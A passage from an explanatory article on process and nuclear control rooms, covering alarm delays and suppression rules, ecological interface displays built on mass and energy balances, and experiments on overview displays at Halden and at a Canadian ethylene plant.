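A delay works on time instead. The control system sounds the alarm only if the reading stays beyond the limit for a set period. Suppose a noisy sensor gives one reading a second, and each reading has a 5 percent chance of being falsely high. Without a delay, a new false alarm starts whenever a high reading follows a normal one:

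**0.95 × 0.05 × 3,600 = 171 false alarms an hour**

If the system waits for three high readings in a row, the count becomes:

**0.95 × 0.05³ × 3,600 = 0.43 false alarms an hour**

A two-second delay would remove more than 99 percent of the alarms caused by noise if each reading's error were independent of the last. Real noise tends to persist for several readings, so the gain is usually smaller. Longer delays also leave the operator less time to respond. A one-minute delay on the tank alarm would let the level rise by another 1.5 percent before the alarm sounded.

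Operators can also shelve an alarm, which removes it from the main list temporarily. This is useful when a faulty sensor keeps repeating a false alarm and a technician is on the way. The alarm should return automatically after a fixed time, because the next shift may not know that someone shelved it. The IEC standard covers separate displays for shelved alarms, out-of-service alarms and alarms that the control system suppresses by design, so operators can look up what is missing from the main list.

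Grouping alarms by first cause, or first-out, helps when one event sets off several together. If low oil pressure trips a compressor, the gas flow, discharge pressure and motor current all fall. The control system lists the low oil pressure alarm at the top and the others beneath it. This requires accurate clocks. If one controller checks its inputs every second and another every tenth of a second, a consequence can appear to come before its cause.

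### One pump stops

Suppressing alarms by plant state helps more during an alarm flood. Engineers decide in advance which alarms are meaningless in a particular state, such as "pump stopped", and the control system hides those alarms while the state lasts.

Suppose a pump sends oil from a feed tank through a furnace and into a distillation column. If the pump trips, an interlock shuts off the furnace within a few minutes because no oil is flowing through it, and the column starts to cool. The plant has two alarm suppression rules, one for when the pump is stopped and one for when the furnace is off.

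| Alarm | Result |
|---|---|
| Feed pump tripped | Shown |
| Pump motor current low | Hidden, pump stopped |
| Pump discharge pressure low | Hidden, pump stopped |
| Feed flow low | Hidden, pump stopped |
| Feed flow far from target | Hidden, pump stopped |
| Furnace tripped by interlock | Shown |
| Fuel gas flow low | Hidden, furnace off |
| Furnace outlet temperature low | Hidden, furnace off |
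| Column temperature low | Hidden, furnace off |
| Column pressure low | Hidden, furnace off |
| Column bottom level low | Shown |
| Feed tank level high | Shown |

The rules reduce twelve alarms to four, each of which requires a different action. The operator should start the spare pump, check that the furnace fuel is shut off, stop the pump under the column before it runs dry, and reduce the flow into the feed tank. The eight hidden alarms signal only the expected lack of flow from a stopped pump and lack of heat from an unlit furnace.

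### A second fault behind the first

Now a gasket on the column also starts to leak flammable vapour, for a reason unrelated to the pump. The pressure in the column falls, which should raise the alarm "column pressure low", but the second rule hides that alarm because the furnace is off. The crew sees the same four alarms as before and carries on restarting the pump while vapour escapes.

The rule hid the leak because it checked only whether the pressure was low. A cooling column might lose 1 bar in half an hour, while this leaking one loses 3 bar in five minutes. A better rule would hide the alarm only while the pressure falls no faster or further than cooling would explain. Engineers would have to work out the expected behaviour for each alarm they suppress, which takes far longer than writing "hide when furnace off".

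The second fault is unlikely for any single alarm, but a large plant can suppress enough alarms for it to matter. If a rule is active for two hours at a time, twenty times a year, it hides its alarm for 40 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 0.46 percent. A fault that happens once in ten years would then fall in the hidden period about once in 2,200 years. A large plant may suppress a thousand alarms this way, and if each has similar odds, one of them will hide a real fault about every two years.

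Even that estimate may be too low, because it treats the faults as independent of the upset. Upsets, when suppression rules are most active, also strain equipment, and a common cause can damage several things at once. At Milford Haven, the storm disturbed several process units in one morning.

The rules also depend on the control system having correct data on the state of the plant. If a faulty contact indicates that a running pump has stopped, the first rule hides four alarms that may be genuine. A safer rule would check the contact against the motor current and stop suppressing the alarms if the two readings conflict.

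Three Mile Island shows that a harmful rule can look reasonable. Engineers could have written a rule that hid the high drain-pipe temperature for half an hour after the relief valve's "closed" signal, on the grounds that the pipe needs time to cool. The shift supervisor explained the high temperature to himself the same way that morning, and the rule would have applied his reasoning automatically, based on the same misleading signal.

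A plant can meet any target for alarm counts by hiding enough alarms, including useful ones, so a falling count doesn't prove that suppression has helped. A fair test would give some crews the full alarm list and others the shortened one on the same simulator, add a second fault to some runs, and compare how soon each crew took the right action.

### Grouping alarms by machine learning

Writing suppression rules by hand for thousands of alarms is slow, so engineers have looked for ways to find related alarms in a plant's records. A program extracts the floods from months or years of alarm logs and groups similar ones together, and an engineer labels each group with its cause. When a new flood begins, the program looks for the most similar group and shows the crew its label. Forecasting programs, by contrast, try to predict alarms before they sound.

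A simple measure of similarity is the number of alarms that two floods share, divided by the number of distinct alarms that appear in either. If the pump trip above happens again and sets off the same twelve alarms, the two floods score 12/12, or 1. More elaborate methods also compare the order of the alarms, but allow for swaps between alarms that arrived close together.

The gasket leak is a problem here too. If a gas detector near the column picks up the vapour, the new flood has thirteen alarms, twelve of which match. Its score is 12/13, or about 0.92, so a program that accepts anything above 0.8 labels the flood "feed pump trip". The gas alarm is the most important of the thirteen, but it barely lowers the score. The display should therefore list any alarm that does not fit the group, and put it above the label.

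Without a gas detector, the leak adds no new alarm, because a pump trip also triggers "column pressure low". The two floods then contain the same twelve alarm names and score as a perfect match. The order or timing of the alarms might differ slightly, but the pressure is the clearest evidence, so the crew needs to see the pressure trend on the screen beside the label.

Past logs also contain few serious accidents. The Milford Haven refinery's earlier floods would probably have given a program many examples of pump trips and power dips to train on, but probably none of a lightning storm followed by a full column behind a valve wrongly marked open. For a flood like that, the program should report that it has no good match instead of offering the nearest one. Engineers also have to retrain the program after each alarm review, because a changed limit or a new delay changes which alarms appear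 and in what order.

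## Displays built on mass and energy balances, tested with nuclear operators at Halden

A mass or energy balance compares several readings with each other, whereas an alarm compares one reading with a fixed limit. The water and heat that enter a vessel must either leave it or stay inside, so if the readings don't add up, something is wrong, even if each is within its limits. At Milford Haven, a balance on the debutaniser would have shown liquid going in and none coming out well before the flare drum overflowed.

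Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out in 1992, is a method for showing mass and energy balances and other physical relations on operators' screens. According to *Designing for Adaptation*, it aims to help workers adapt to novelty and change. Designers can't list every fault in advance, but they know which physical laws govern the plant, and many faults make the plant appear to break one of them. The method's main test in the nuclear field took place at the Halden laboratory in 2005, with crews from a working plant.

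### Ten kilograms a second

Suppose a tank of cold water has one pipe in and one pipe out. The inflow meter reads 100 kg/s, the outflow meter reads 90 kg/s, and the level is steady at 50 percent. The alarm limits are 80 and 120 kg/s for both flows and 40 and 60 percent for the level, so no alarm sounds. A balance finds the problem by subtraction:

**unaccounted flow = inflow − outflow − rate at which the contents grow**

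**100 − 90 − 0 = 10 kg/s**

In ten minutes that comes to 6,000 kg, or six cubic metres. The water may be running across a floor somewhere, but a bad sensor would produce the same figures:

| Possible cause | True state | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Leak between the two meters | 10 kg/s is escaping | Water level in the floor drains |
| Inflow meter reads too high | 90 in, 90 out | Power drawn by the supply pump |
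| Outflow meter reads too low | 100 in, 100 out | A flow meter further downstream |
| Level sensor is stuck | The tank is filling at 10 kg/s | A second level sensor |

If the tank has a floor area of 20 square metres and the level sensor is stuck, the water would be rising 30 cm every ten minutes without the level reading changing. An operator who mistook the imbalance for a leak and added water would make the tank overflow sooner. Because the balance shows only that something is wrong, the display must also give operators easy access to the separate readings so they can find the cause.

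Two faults can also cancel each other out. If 100 kg/s flows in, 10 kg/s leaks and the outflow meter reads 10 kg/s too high, the display shows 100 kg/s in, 100 kg/s out and a perfect balance.

Small leaks are hard to distinguish from normal meter error. If each meter is accurate to 1 percent, the typical error in the difference is √(1² + 0.9²), or about 1.3 kg/s. A leak of 10 kg/s is well above that error, but a leak of 1 kg/s is not. A large reactor takes in well over 1,000 kg of water a second, so a 1 percent error in one meter would be enough to hide a 10 kg/s leak.

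Engineers can also estimate such relations from a plant's past data, as they have for the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant. In ecological design, engineers derive the relations from physics, so they hold even in states the plant has never been in.

### From purposes to pumps

The designer finds the relations worth displaying by describing the plant at five levels, which Rasmussen called the abstraction hierarchy. The top level is the plant's purpose, and the bottom level is the physical appearance of its parts. From anything on one level, the designer can look one level up to see why it is there and one level down to see how it works.

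Lau and Jamieson (2006) designed displays of this kind for a Swedish plant in *Ecological interface design for the condenser subsystems of a boiling water reactor*. In a boiling-water reactor, water boils in the reactor and the steam goes straight to the turbine. The steam then enters the condenser, where tubes of cold seawater turn it back into water. The water collects in a reservoir called the hotwell, and the feedwater system pumps it back to the reactor.

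The condenser entries below follow their analysis. The feedwater entries are a simplified equivalent.

| Level | Condenser | Feedwater system |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Condense steam efficiently, with little pollution | Keep the reactor supplied with water |
| Abstract function | Heat lost by the steam equals heat gained by the seawater | Water leaving the hotwell equals water reaching the reactor |
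| Generalised function | Pumping, heat exchange, making a vacuum | Pumping, heating, regulating flow |
| Physical function | Six seawater pumps, six sets of tubes, ejectors that remove gas | Feedwater pumps, heaters, valves |
| Physical form | Size and position of each component | Size and position of each component |

A mimic display mostly shows the pumps, tubes and valves. The operator has to recall the upper levels of the hierarchy from memory, and the hardest to recall during an upset is abstract function, the level of physical laws. Lau and Jamieson also found this level the slowest to analyze. They left out the level of physical form because a pump's size and position don't matter in a simulator.

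The levels help the operator trace a symptom to a faulty component without knowing beforehand which fault to look for. Suppose the pressure in the condenser rises slowly, so the turbine gets less work out of the steam and the plant serves its purpose less well. On the level below, the seawater is carrying off less heat than the steam gives up. Below that, five sets of tubes are exchanging heat normally and the sixth is not. Among the components, the pump that feeds the sixth set is drawing less electricity than the other pumps.

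### Graphics that change shape

The designer then turns each relation into a shape that looks regular when the relation holds. On the condenser display, six bars show how much electricity each seawater pump uses, and a line joins the tops of the bars. The line is flat when the pumps are working equally hard and dips at a weak pump, so the operator can see the dip without reading six numbers.

The mass balance shows the flows into and out of the condenser as two horizontal bars, with the inflow above the outflow and a line joining their ends. The line is vertical when the flows are equal and slants when they differ, and its angle shows how fast the hotwell should be filling or emptying. A vertical bar between the two horizontal bars shows how much water the hotwell holds.

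With 100 kg/s flowing in and 90 kg/s flowing out, the line would slant to indicate filling. If the bar for the contents then failed to rise, the operator would see that the line and the bar did not match.

The energy balance works in the same way, with one bar for the heat lost by the steam and another for the heat gained by the seawater. The computer finds the second from the flow and the temperatures:

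**heat gained = seawater flow × heat capacity × temperature rise**

Warming a kilogram of seawater by one degree Celsius takes about 4 kilojoules. If 8,000 kg of seawater flows through each set of tubes per second and warms by 10 °C, each set removes 320 megawatts of heat, and six sets remove 1,920 megawatts. If the steam is giving up 2,100 megawatts, 180 megawatts are unaccounted for, and the line between the two bars tilts. Either the condenser is heating up or a sensor is wrong.

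The display also plots condenser pressure against water temperature as a dot, with a curve marking the boiling point. The operator sees the dot approach the curve as the water gets closer to boiling. Nuclear safety displays use the same relation to show the subcooling margin, a number that approaches zero as the water gets closer to boiling.

The choice of shapes follows Rasmussen's division of human work into three kinds: practised perception and movement, applying stored rules, and reasoning from principles. Reasoning is the slowest and the easiest to get wrong under pressure, so an ecological display lets operators see results they would otherwise have to reason out. It condenses the plant only modestly, because it keeps the components on the screen and adds the balances to them.

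### Six crews and three displays

*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment comparing displays for the secondary side of a nuclear plant, made up of the turbine, condenser and feedwater systems. Six licensed crews used the displays on a full-scope simulator of their own plant, a 1,200-megawatt boiling-water reactor. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator. Only the turbine operators' results are relevant here, because the ecological displays did not cover the reactor.

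The researchers tested three types of display:

- The traditional displays were computerised versions of the plant's old wall panels.
- The advanced displays kept the same mimic diagrams, but process experts had added small trend graphs and some graphics that combined readings.
- The ecological displays came from the method described above. For systems they did not cover, operators used the traditional displays.

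The alarms were the same in all three conditions, and so was the way of operating the controls.

Each crew worked through six scenarios, three with anticipated faults, which the plant's procedures covered, and three with unanticipated faults, which the procedures could not resolve. Each scenario began with a detection phase of five to ten minutes, before any alarm sounded. The researchers then froze the simulator briefly for a questionnaire. The first alarm sounded within a minute of the restart, and the crew then dealt with the fault in a mitigation phase of 30 to 40 minutes. Every crew used each display once with an anticipated fault and once with an unanticipated one, in a balanced order.

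The researchers scored the operators with Halden's Operator Performance Assessment System (OPAS). Before the experiment, process experts wrote down the best solution to each scenario and broke it into items, such as noticing a particular change or taking a particular action in time. During the run, an expert watched the operators and gave them 0 to 3 points for each item. The final score is the unweighted average of these points.

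OPAS has no pass mark, so it shows only whether operators did better in one condition than in another. Its plain average also counts a minor item as much as a critical one. But it measures what operators did, including what they said and how they tried to solve the problem.

The operators also rated the difficulty of their work on five questions, with answers from 1 to 7. The researchers used these ratings to remove the influence of workload from the scores, and then tested whether the displays made a difference:

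| Effect on the adjusted score | F | p |
|---|---|---|
| Display | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Display and type of fault | 1.97 | 0.19 |
| Display and phase | 8.09 | below 0.01 |
| Display, type of fault and phase | 6.08 | 0.02 |

F compares the variation an effect accounts for with the variation left over, and p is the chance of getting an F at least that large if the effect did not exist. Taken over the whole experiment, the display made no reliable difference. The last row means that the difference between displays depended on both the type of fault and the phase. It accounted for 12 percent of the variation in the scores, with F(2,9) = 6.08. (A scanned copy of the paper garbles this value as 45.08, but the table in the paper gives 6.08.)

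The ecological displays had a marked advantage in one of the four situations, when an unanticipated fault was developing and no alarm had sounded yet. All three displays did about equally well when the fault was anticipated or the alarm had already sounded.

An alarm list is no help in that situation, so the result matters if it is real. But it doesn't quite match the researchers' prediction that ecological displays would do better in general, and most of all with unanticipated faults. A clear result in the second row of the table would have supported that prediction, but p was 0.19 there. The advantage appeared only when they also split the scenarios by phase.

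The comparison also rests on few observations. Six crews, six scenarios and two phases gave 72 scores, so each of the twelve averages comes from six operators. One or two exceptional performances could change such an average substantially.

Adjusting the scores for workload may also have removed part of the displays' benefit, because Lau and colleagues say that both the advanced and the ecological displays seemed to reduce workload compared with the traditional ones. They wanted to isolate support for problem solving, which is a fair aim, but a plant manager would also care about the unadjusted scores. The correlation between workload and performance was only 0.31, so the adjustment probably did not change the results greatly.

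### What the crews understood

In 2008, Catherine Burns and colleagues published an analysis of the crews' situation awareness in the same experiment. The ecological displays again had an advantage over the traditional ones only when the plant's procedures did not cover the fault. The researchers concluded that ecological displays need task-based displays beside them for work that follows procedures.

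The agreement between the two analyses is encouraging, but it is not a replication, since the same six crews produced both sets of data.

Kwok's 2007 thesis, *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant*, measured these crews' situation awareness in three ways, including SACRI and Halden's own open questions. She concluded, more modestly, that operators new to the ecological displays developed moderate to good awareness, comparable to that of operators using traditional displays. She expected awareness with the ecological displays to improve with training and experience.

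The crews trained for six hours on the first day and one hour on the second, and they already knew the plant behind the traditional displays from their daily work. Matching a familiar display after seven hours of training is a respectable result, but the new displays did no better than the traditional ones, and the experiment did not test the predicted improvement with experience.

### A petrochemical simulator

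The Halden displays were based only on an analysis of the plant. Designers can also analyse the operator's tasks and show what each step requires. Jamieson (2007), in *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control*, compared the two approaches on an industrial simulator, where professional operators had to detect, diagnose and respond to several kinds of event. Some used the plant's current displays, some an ecological display, and others an ecological display with task information added.

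Operators using either new display finished the trials faster and took fewer control actions. Only those using the combined display also diagnosed faults better and earned better performance scores.

In Jamieson's experiment, showing operators the physics alone made them faster and more efficient, but their diagnosis improved only when task information was added. This casts doubt on the claim that seeing the physics is what helps operators diagnose a fault. A likely explanation is that operators can see from a balance that something is wrong and roughly where, but still need to know the expected values and the next step for their task.

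### Korean and Russian trials

Kim, Suh and colleagues in Korea built an ecological display for the primary side of a nuclear plant, the half with the reactor, which the Halden experiment had left out (*Empirical research on an ecological interface design for improving situation awareness*, 2012). Operators had better situation awareness with a mimic display and the ecological display together than with the mimic alone. But they tested only three operators, on a mock-up that simulated part of a plant. The operators also had more information when they used both displays, so the benefit may have come from the extra readings and not from the form of the display.

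A Russian trial produced much larger effects on a narrower task. In *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Supporting Cognitive Activity*, Anokhin and Ivkin designed a display for the drum-separators of the RBMK, the type of reactor used at Chernobyl. Drum-separators are horizontal vessels, about 30 metres long, in which steam separates from water. If the automatic controller fails, the operator must keep the water level within limits by hand.

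When the operator changes the feedwater flow, the water level in the drum can move in the wrong direction at first. If the level is falling, the operator adds feedwater. This water is colder than the mixture in the drum, so some of the steam bubbles collapse, the mixture shrinks and the level falls further. The operator then adds even more. Once the water has passed through the reactor and heated up, the level rises steeply and may cross the upper limit.

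For each drum, the display showed a bar for the steam flowing out above a bar for the water flowing in. A line joined the two bars and was vertical when the flows balanced. The display also plotted the drum's water level over the last three minutes and a calculated forecast for the next three. Operators need the forecast because they can't foresee the shrinking from a mass balance alone.

Six licensed operators from the Leningrad plant did four exercises and three realistic scenarios on its full-scope simulator, once with the old instruments and once with the new ecological display. Across the 42 pairs of runs, they finished faster with the ecological display in about 80 percent and took their first action sooner in 92 percent.

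Automatic protection activated eight times with the old instruments, and four of those were full reactor shutdowns. It activated twice with the ecological display, and both times it only reduced the reactor's power.

The trial had two weaknesses that probably inflated these figures. In the exercises, the operators always used the old instruments first, so they had already practised each disturbance when they came to the new display. Some of the old gauges were also on panels at the back of the room, so operators walked back and forth to read them, whereas they could read the new display while standing at the controls. An ordinary screen with the same readings might have saved much of that time.

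The advantage also shrank when the automatic controller failed mid-scenario. The operators could see the level and the flows, but the display did not compare them with the controller's commands, so they waited to be sure the controller was at fault. Anokhin and Ivkin recommended adding such a comparison.

They also found that it could be unsafe for operators to go straight to the feedwater flow that the display marked as matching the steam flow. The mark was correct, but if the present flow was far too low, moving directly to it could set off the shrinking and steep rise described above. Anokhin and Ivkin proposed a second pointer to give an interim target, like the aircraft instruments that guide a pilot towards a course in stages.

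### Objections and replies

Six crews, six operators and three operators are small samples from which to draw conclusions about control rooms in general, though such samples are normal in the field because licensed operators are scarce and a day on a full-scope simulator is expensive. In the Halden experiment, the researchers who designed the displays also ran the evaluation, and the expert who scored the operators could presumably see which display they were using. Lau and colleagues cite studies in which a single expert's live scoring agreed well with other raters and with computer logs.

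Another objection is that the displays covered only half the plant. Operators worked with a mixture of ecological and traditional screens, which may have hidden some of the benefit or made it difficult to switch between them. Lau and colleagues accept this limitation but add that a real plant would probably have a mixture too. They are right, since plants usually modernise in stages.

The lack of any gain after the first alarm is harder to explain. The theory predicts that ecological displays should help operators solve unfamiliar problems, such as an unanticipated fault. Lau and colleagues suggest that the mitigation phase involved less problem solving than they had assumed, because operators spent much of it carrying out a plan they had already made. They also point out that operators used the same controls in every condition. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed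 them after seeing the result. An experiment could test them by scoring diagnosis and execution separately, or by redesigning the controls along with the displays.

Lau and Jamieson acknowledged that the plant would need additional sensors to fill the condenser display with data, or would have to derive the values from existing ones. Each added sensor could also fail. A simulator can supply any quantity its model calculates, including many that the real plant does not measure, so the Halden crews saw a display with more information than their own plant could have provided.

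St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, gradually added noise to the sensors of a simulated water-heating process. At every noise level, people using an ecological display reached their targets faster than people using another display. This is some evidence against the worry that a balance computed from several noisy readings would be useless.

This does not address sensors with a constant error. Noise makes the line on a balance tremble around the correct position, but a meter that always reads 10 kg/s too high tilts the line and holds it there, as a leak would. An ecological display therefore needs the same sensor validation as a safety parameter display before operators can safely act on it.

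The design work seems affordable. An analyst with no previous knowledge of nuclear plants took about three person-months to analyse the condenser, with ten days of help from a process expert. If the turbine and feedwater systems each took as long, analysing the secondary side would take nine person-months, not counting the work of drawing and programming the screens. An experienced analyst would need less time. This is a small expense for a new control room, but a plant that wants to improve only a few screens could add trend graphs for much less.

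Proponents also object to the way critics describe the method. According to *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* (2018), a blog post by one of its developers, the method is a process for exploring a field of work and has no characteristic look. A bad result for one set of bars and lines would therefore count against that design, not the method. This is reasonable, but it makes the method difficult to refute, because experiments can show only whether particular displays help, and supporters can always blame a failure on poor application.

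### Adoption

The nuclear industry has been slow to adopt the method. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Ecological Interface Design in the Nuclear Domain*, attributed this to a shortage of tests in realistic settings. Four years later, Kim and colleagues wrote that the industry had not adopted the method, and gave the same reason. Researchers have continued to study it one system at a time. For example, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ecological interface design and evaluation for feedwater dearating system in NPPs*, applied it to the equipment that removes dissolved gas from a nuclear plant's feedwater.

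Individual ideas are more widely used than the full method. The advanced displays at Halden already contained graphics that combined several readings, which process experts had added without a five-level analysis. Designers of large-screen overviews have also borrowed shapes that look regular in normal operation. Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek (2014), in *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, expect the word "ecological" to become increasingly redundant as designers in general turn to supporting productive thinking. A plant with a flow meter on each pipe can show a mass balance beside a tank level without adopting the theory.

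## Overview displays tested at Halden, in Idaho and at an ethylene plant

An operator can notice a lopsided mass balance only if the page that contains it is open. At Novovoronezh, with one free display and more than 1,500 pages, that page is usually closed. An overview display keeps the main readings of the whole plant or one large part of it always in view, so the operator doesn't have to guess which page to open.

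Overview displays are now common in nuclear control rooms, but experiments have had mixed results on how much they help. At a Canadian ethylene plant, operators with redesigned screens dealt with upsets in about 40 percent less time. Most of the nuclear experiments, at Halden and at Idaho National Laboratory, found small differences or none.

### The keyhole effect

An operator with a small screen sees only part of the plant at a time, much as someone looking through a keyhole sees only part of a room. Researchers call this the keyhole effect. In the old control rooms, operators could step back from the wall to get an overview, but stepping back from a monitor doesn't show them any more of the plant.

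Suppose a feedwater pump fails and the operator opens its page to start the spare. Meanwhile, the condenser pressure slowly rises. With a wall of gauges, the operator might have noticed the moving needle in their peripheral vision, but the screen shows no change until the pressure reaches its alarm limit and another line appears in the alarm list.

According to the OECD Halden Reactor Project's *Installation of Halden Reactor Project Digital Interface Prototypes* (2013), operators also get lost among the display pages. They often ask for more monitors, but the Halden researchers think extra monitors often don't help, because they show the same poorly designed pages.

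### Making readings comparable

Halden's main approach is Information Rich Design, a set of rules for fitting more useful information into each display. Its developers created it for offshore oil and gas platforms, where operators need to catch small deviations early. The basic element is a small trend graph with the exact value beside it. Designers line up many of these graphs and scale them so that normal values fall at the same height.

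One way to do this is to express each reading's distance from normal as a fraction of the distance to its alarm limit:

**deviation = (reading − normal value) ÷ (alarm limit − normal value)**

Take a vessel with a pressure gauge that runs from 0 to 10 MPa and a level gauge that runs from 0 to 100 percent:

| | Pressure | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Normal value | 7.0 MPa | 50% |
| High alarm limit | 7.5 MPa | 60% |
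| Present reading | 7.3 MPa | 54% |
| Movement on an ordinary gauge | 3% of the scale | 4% of the scale |
| Deviation | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The level seems to have moved further on the ordinary gauges, but scaling shows the operator that the pressure is closer to its alarm limit. For readings below normal, the designer divides by the distance from normal to the low alarm limit and gives the result a minus sign. Every reading is then 0 when it is normal and 1 or −1 when its alarm sounds, so twenty readings side by side form a flat row when all are normal.

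The trend also shows whether a deviation is growing or shrinking. If the pressure's deviation has risen from 0.2 to 0.6 in ten minutes, at that rate it will reach the alarm limit in another ten. If it has fallen from 0.9 to 0.6, the operator can probably leave it alone.

These displays need the correct normal value for each reading. Feedwater flow at half power is roughly half the flow at full power, so a display that always used the full-power value as normal would show a large deviation at half power. The computer therefore has to look up the normal value for the plant's present state. If it misidentifies that state, it can make healthy readings look abnormal or hide a real deviation, much as a bad alarm suppression rule can.

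A stuck sensor is harder to spot. If the level transmitter freezes at the 50 percent setpoint, the display shows zero deviation, which looks normal. The graph becomes perfectly straight, without the small wobble a real level usually has, but an operator glancing at twenty small graphs could easily mistake the straight line for good control.

### Colour, position and logic

The older screens at the Canadian ethylene plant used colour for almost everything, which made a red alarm harder to notice. *Supporting Key Console Operator Interactions through the Control System Interface* (Errington, DeMaere and Wade, 2005) describes tag names in dim green, targets in white, measured values in cyan and valve outputs in yellow. The control valves were yellow, green or blue depending on how they were being operated, and the pipes were coloured too.

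Halden's "Dull Screen" principle, which its designers took partly from map-making, reserves bright colours such as red and yellow for warnings and alarms. Pipes, vessels and other things that never change appear in faded grey. The readings that operators check regularly stand out more than the grey parts but less than the alarms. Because the grey parts attract little attention, designers can put more readings on the screen before it looks crowded.

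Designers also give each item a permanent place, which restores an advantage of the old panels. They may divide a wall-sized display into zones for the process, the alarms and the safety functions, so an operator checking safety always looks at the same spot.

Function-oriented displays, another Halden concept, summarize the plant by function. Designers identify the functions by asking why the plant needs each piece of equipment and how it fulfils each function. In one version for a boiling-water reactor, four circles represent the reactor, the condenser, the turbine and operation at power. Each circle has sectors for steps in bringing the plant from cold shutdown to full power.

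Each sector has a list of conditions. A sector for starting a feedwater pump might require an open suction valve, sufficient oil pressure and enough water in the tank. If all three conditions are met, the sector turns blue or green. If only some are met, it is grey, and the operator can select it to see what is missing. Designers can also have the computer ignore a condition when it does not matter in the plant's present state.

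This condenses the plant far more than a row of trends does, since one sector can stand for a dozen measurements. But a sector is the same grey whether one condition is missing or several, and it doesn't show when a condition is about to fail. A mistake in the rule for ignoring conditions could turn a sector blue when the equipment isn't ready.

### Four levels of detail

An overview cannot replace the detailed pages, so designers arrange all the pages in a hierarchy. ISA-101, the American standard for operator screens in process plants, describes four levels. The ethylene plant used a similar arrangement fifteen years before the standard appeared in 2015:

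| Level | What it covers | Place on the ethylene plant's console |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything one operator is responsible for | Four screens along the top |
| 2 | One process unit, such as a distillation column | Left working screen |
| 3 | Part of that unit in more detail | Right working screen |
| 4 | One control loop or instrument | Panels below the level 2 and 3 pictures |

The ethylene plant's designers kept all four levels visible together, whereas in many control systems opening a detailed page covers the broader one. When an operator opened a page, the system brought up related ones. When an operator clicked on a valve or reading, its details and recent trend appeared at once. The console also had a second, identical pair of working screens so another operator could help during an upset.

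Some of these ideas came from the old panels. Operators had liked having a paper chart recorder beside a controller. They also used to pull a controller partly out of the panel to remind themselves and the next shift that it was not in its normal mode. On the new screens, a magenta mark served as this reminder.

### The ethylene plant study

NOVA Chemicals, which owns the plant, has three ethylene plants at Joffre in Alberta. Two date from 1979 and 1982 and had traditional screens. The third started up in 2000 with the new screens, which followed a design by the Abnormal Situation Management (ASM) Consortium, a group of chemical and refining companies, service providers and universities led by the control system manufacturer Honeywell.

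In 2004, 21 operators volunteered for a comparison, ten using the traditional screens and eleven the ASM screens. Each group worked on a training simulator of its own plant, with screens it had used for several years, according to Errington's *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* (Chemical Processing, 2006). The traditional console also had eight screens, but each showed one page at a time. Training coordinators drew up matching faults for the two plants, based on past incidents.

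| Average result | Traditional screens | ASM screens |
|---|---|---|
| Events detected before the first alarm | 10% | 48% |
| Scenarios handled successfully | 70% | 96% |
| Time to complete a scenario | 18.1 minutes | 10.6 minutes |

Completion times also varied much less among the operators who used the ASM screens.

Each operator faced nine scenarios, but the published times cover four of them. The percentages are also consistent with four scenarios per operator. They match exactly if operators detected 4 of 40 events early with the traditional screens and 21 of 44 with the new ones, and solved 28 of 40 scenarios with the traditional screens and 42 of 44 with the new ones. If the researchers chose those four scenarios after seeing the results, the new screens' advantage could be exaggerated.

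They tested the completion times at an 80 percent confidence level, which accepts a one-in-five risk of a false positive instead of the usual one in twenty. The result also meets the usual standard, since F(1,19) = 11.689 gives a p-value of about 0.003, although the paper reports it as below 0.001.

More seriously, the two groups differed in their plants as well as their screens. The third plant was about twenty years newer, and its operators had trained extensively on simulators before it started up. Its alarm limits may also have been different. Wider limits would have given its operators longer to notice an event before the first alarm, which would raise their detection rate regardless of their screens.

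Control Global's *From the innovation track* reports that the groups of operators had worked at the console for a similar number of years and that the ASM group did about the same or slightly better on the pre-test. This makes a large difference in skill unlikely, but doesn't rule out a difference between the plants.

Even if the ASM screens produced the whole gain, the overview may be responsible for only part of it. The screens also had built-in trends, quieter colours and simpler navigation, and the study did not test these features separately.

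NOVA Chemicals and the ASM Consortium paid for the study, and two of its three authors were partners in a firm that designs operator interfaces. The team estimated from the plant's incident records that the ASM screens could save about $800,000 a year.

The magazine PTQ was still using the figures in 2025 to support the case for advanced operator displays. It reports a 37 percent improvement in success rate, while Errington and colleagues reported 25 percent. Both describe the same rise from 70 to about 96 percent, which is about 26 percentage points, or 37 percent of the starting value.

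### Large screens at Halden

Halden's experiments mostly used licensed nuclear operators and tested whether a large overview display on the front wall helps a crew that already has good screens on its desks.

Braseth and Fernandes (2024), in *Overview Displays for Nuclear Control Rooms*, summarise two studies in the control room of Halden's own research reactor, neither of which found that an overview display did any harm. In the first, from 2019, crews of two had better situation awareness, performed better and reported less workload with the overview. The gap between the stronger and weaker crews also narrowed. The second study, a year later, found acceptable performance with and without the overview and no clear effect on workload or communication. Operators said afterwards that they had used it for planning and long-term monitoring.

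Other Halden researchers moved to simpler tasks, in which operators answer questions about the plant as fast and accurately as they can. These tasks give many more measurements than a full accident scenario. In Fernandes, Braseth and colleagues' *Exploring the Effects of Large Screen Overview Displays* (2020), operators answered more accurately with the workstation screens but tended to answer faster with the large screen. They were fastest and most accurate when they worked in teams. The researchers found no conclusive evidence in favour of either display.

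The speed and accuracy results should be considered together, because an operator who reads a number from a distant wall may save the time it takes to find it on the desk but can also misread it. For a crew deciding whether to cut emergency cooling, accuracy matters more than saving a few seconds.

*Measuring Nuclear Control Room Operators' Performance in the Context of Overview Displays* (Fernandes, Braseth and McDonald, 2024) reports two further studies on a full-scope simulator of a pressurised-water reactor, one with twelve licensed operators and the other with thirteen. Each operator worked alone under three conditions: with the workstation screens, with the overview, and with both. In each trial, they had ten minutes to answer up to 30 questions on a tablet, such as whether a safety signal had been reset or how much auxiliary feedwater was flowing.

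The twelve operators in Study 1 used a large overview in the same style as their workstation screens. They answered 90 percent of the questions correctly and averaged 9 seconds per question. Neither figure differed significantly between the three conditions, so the study found no evidence that the overview helped or hurt.

### Does a mismatched overview do harm?

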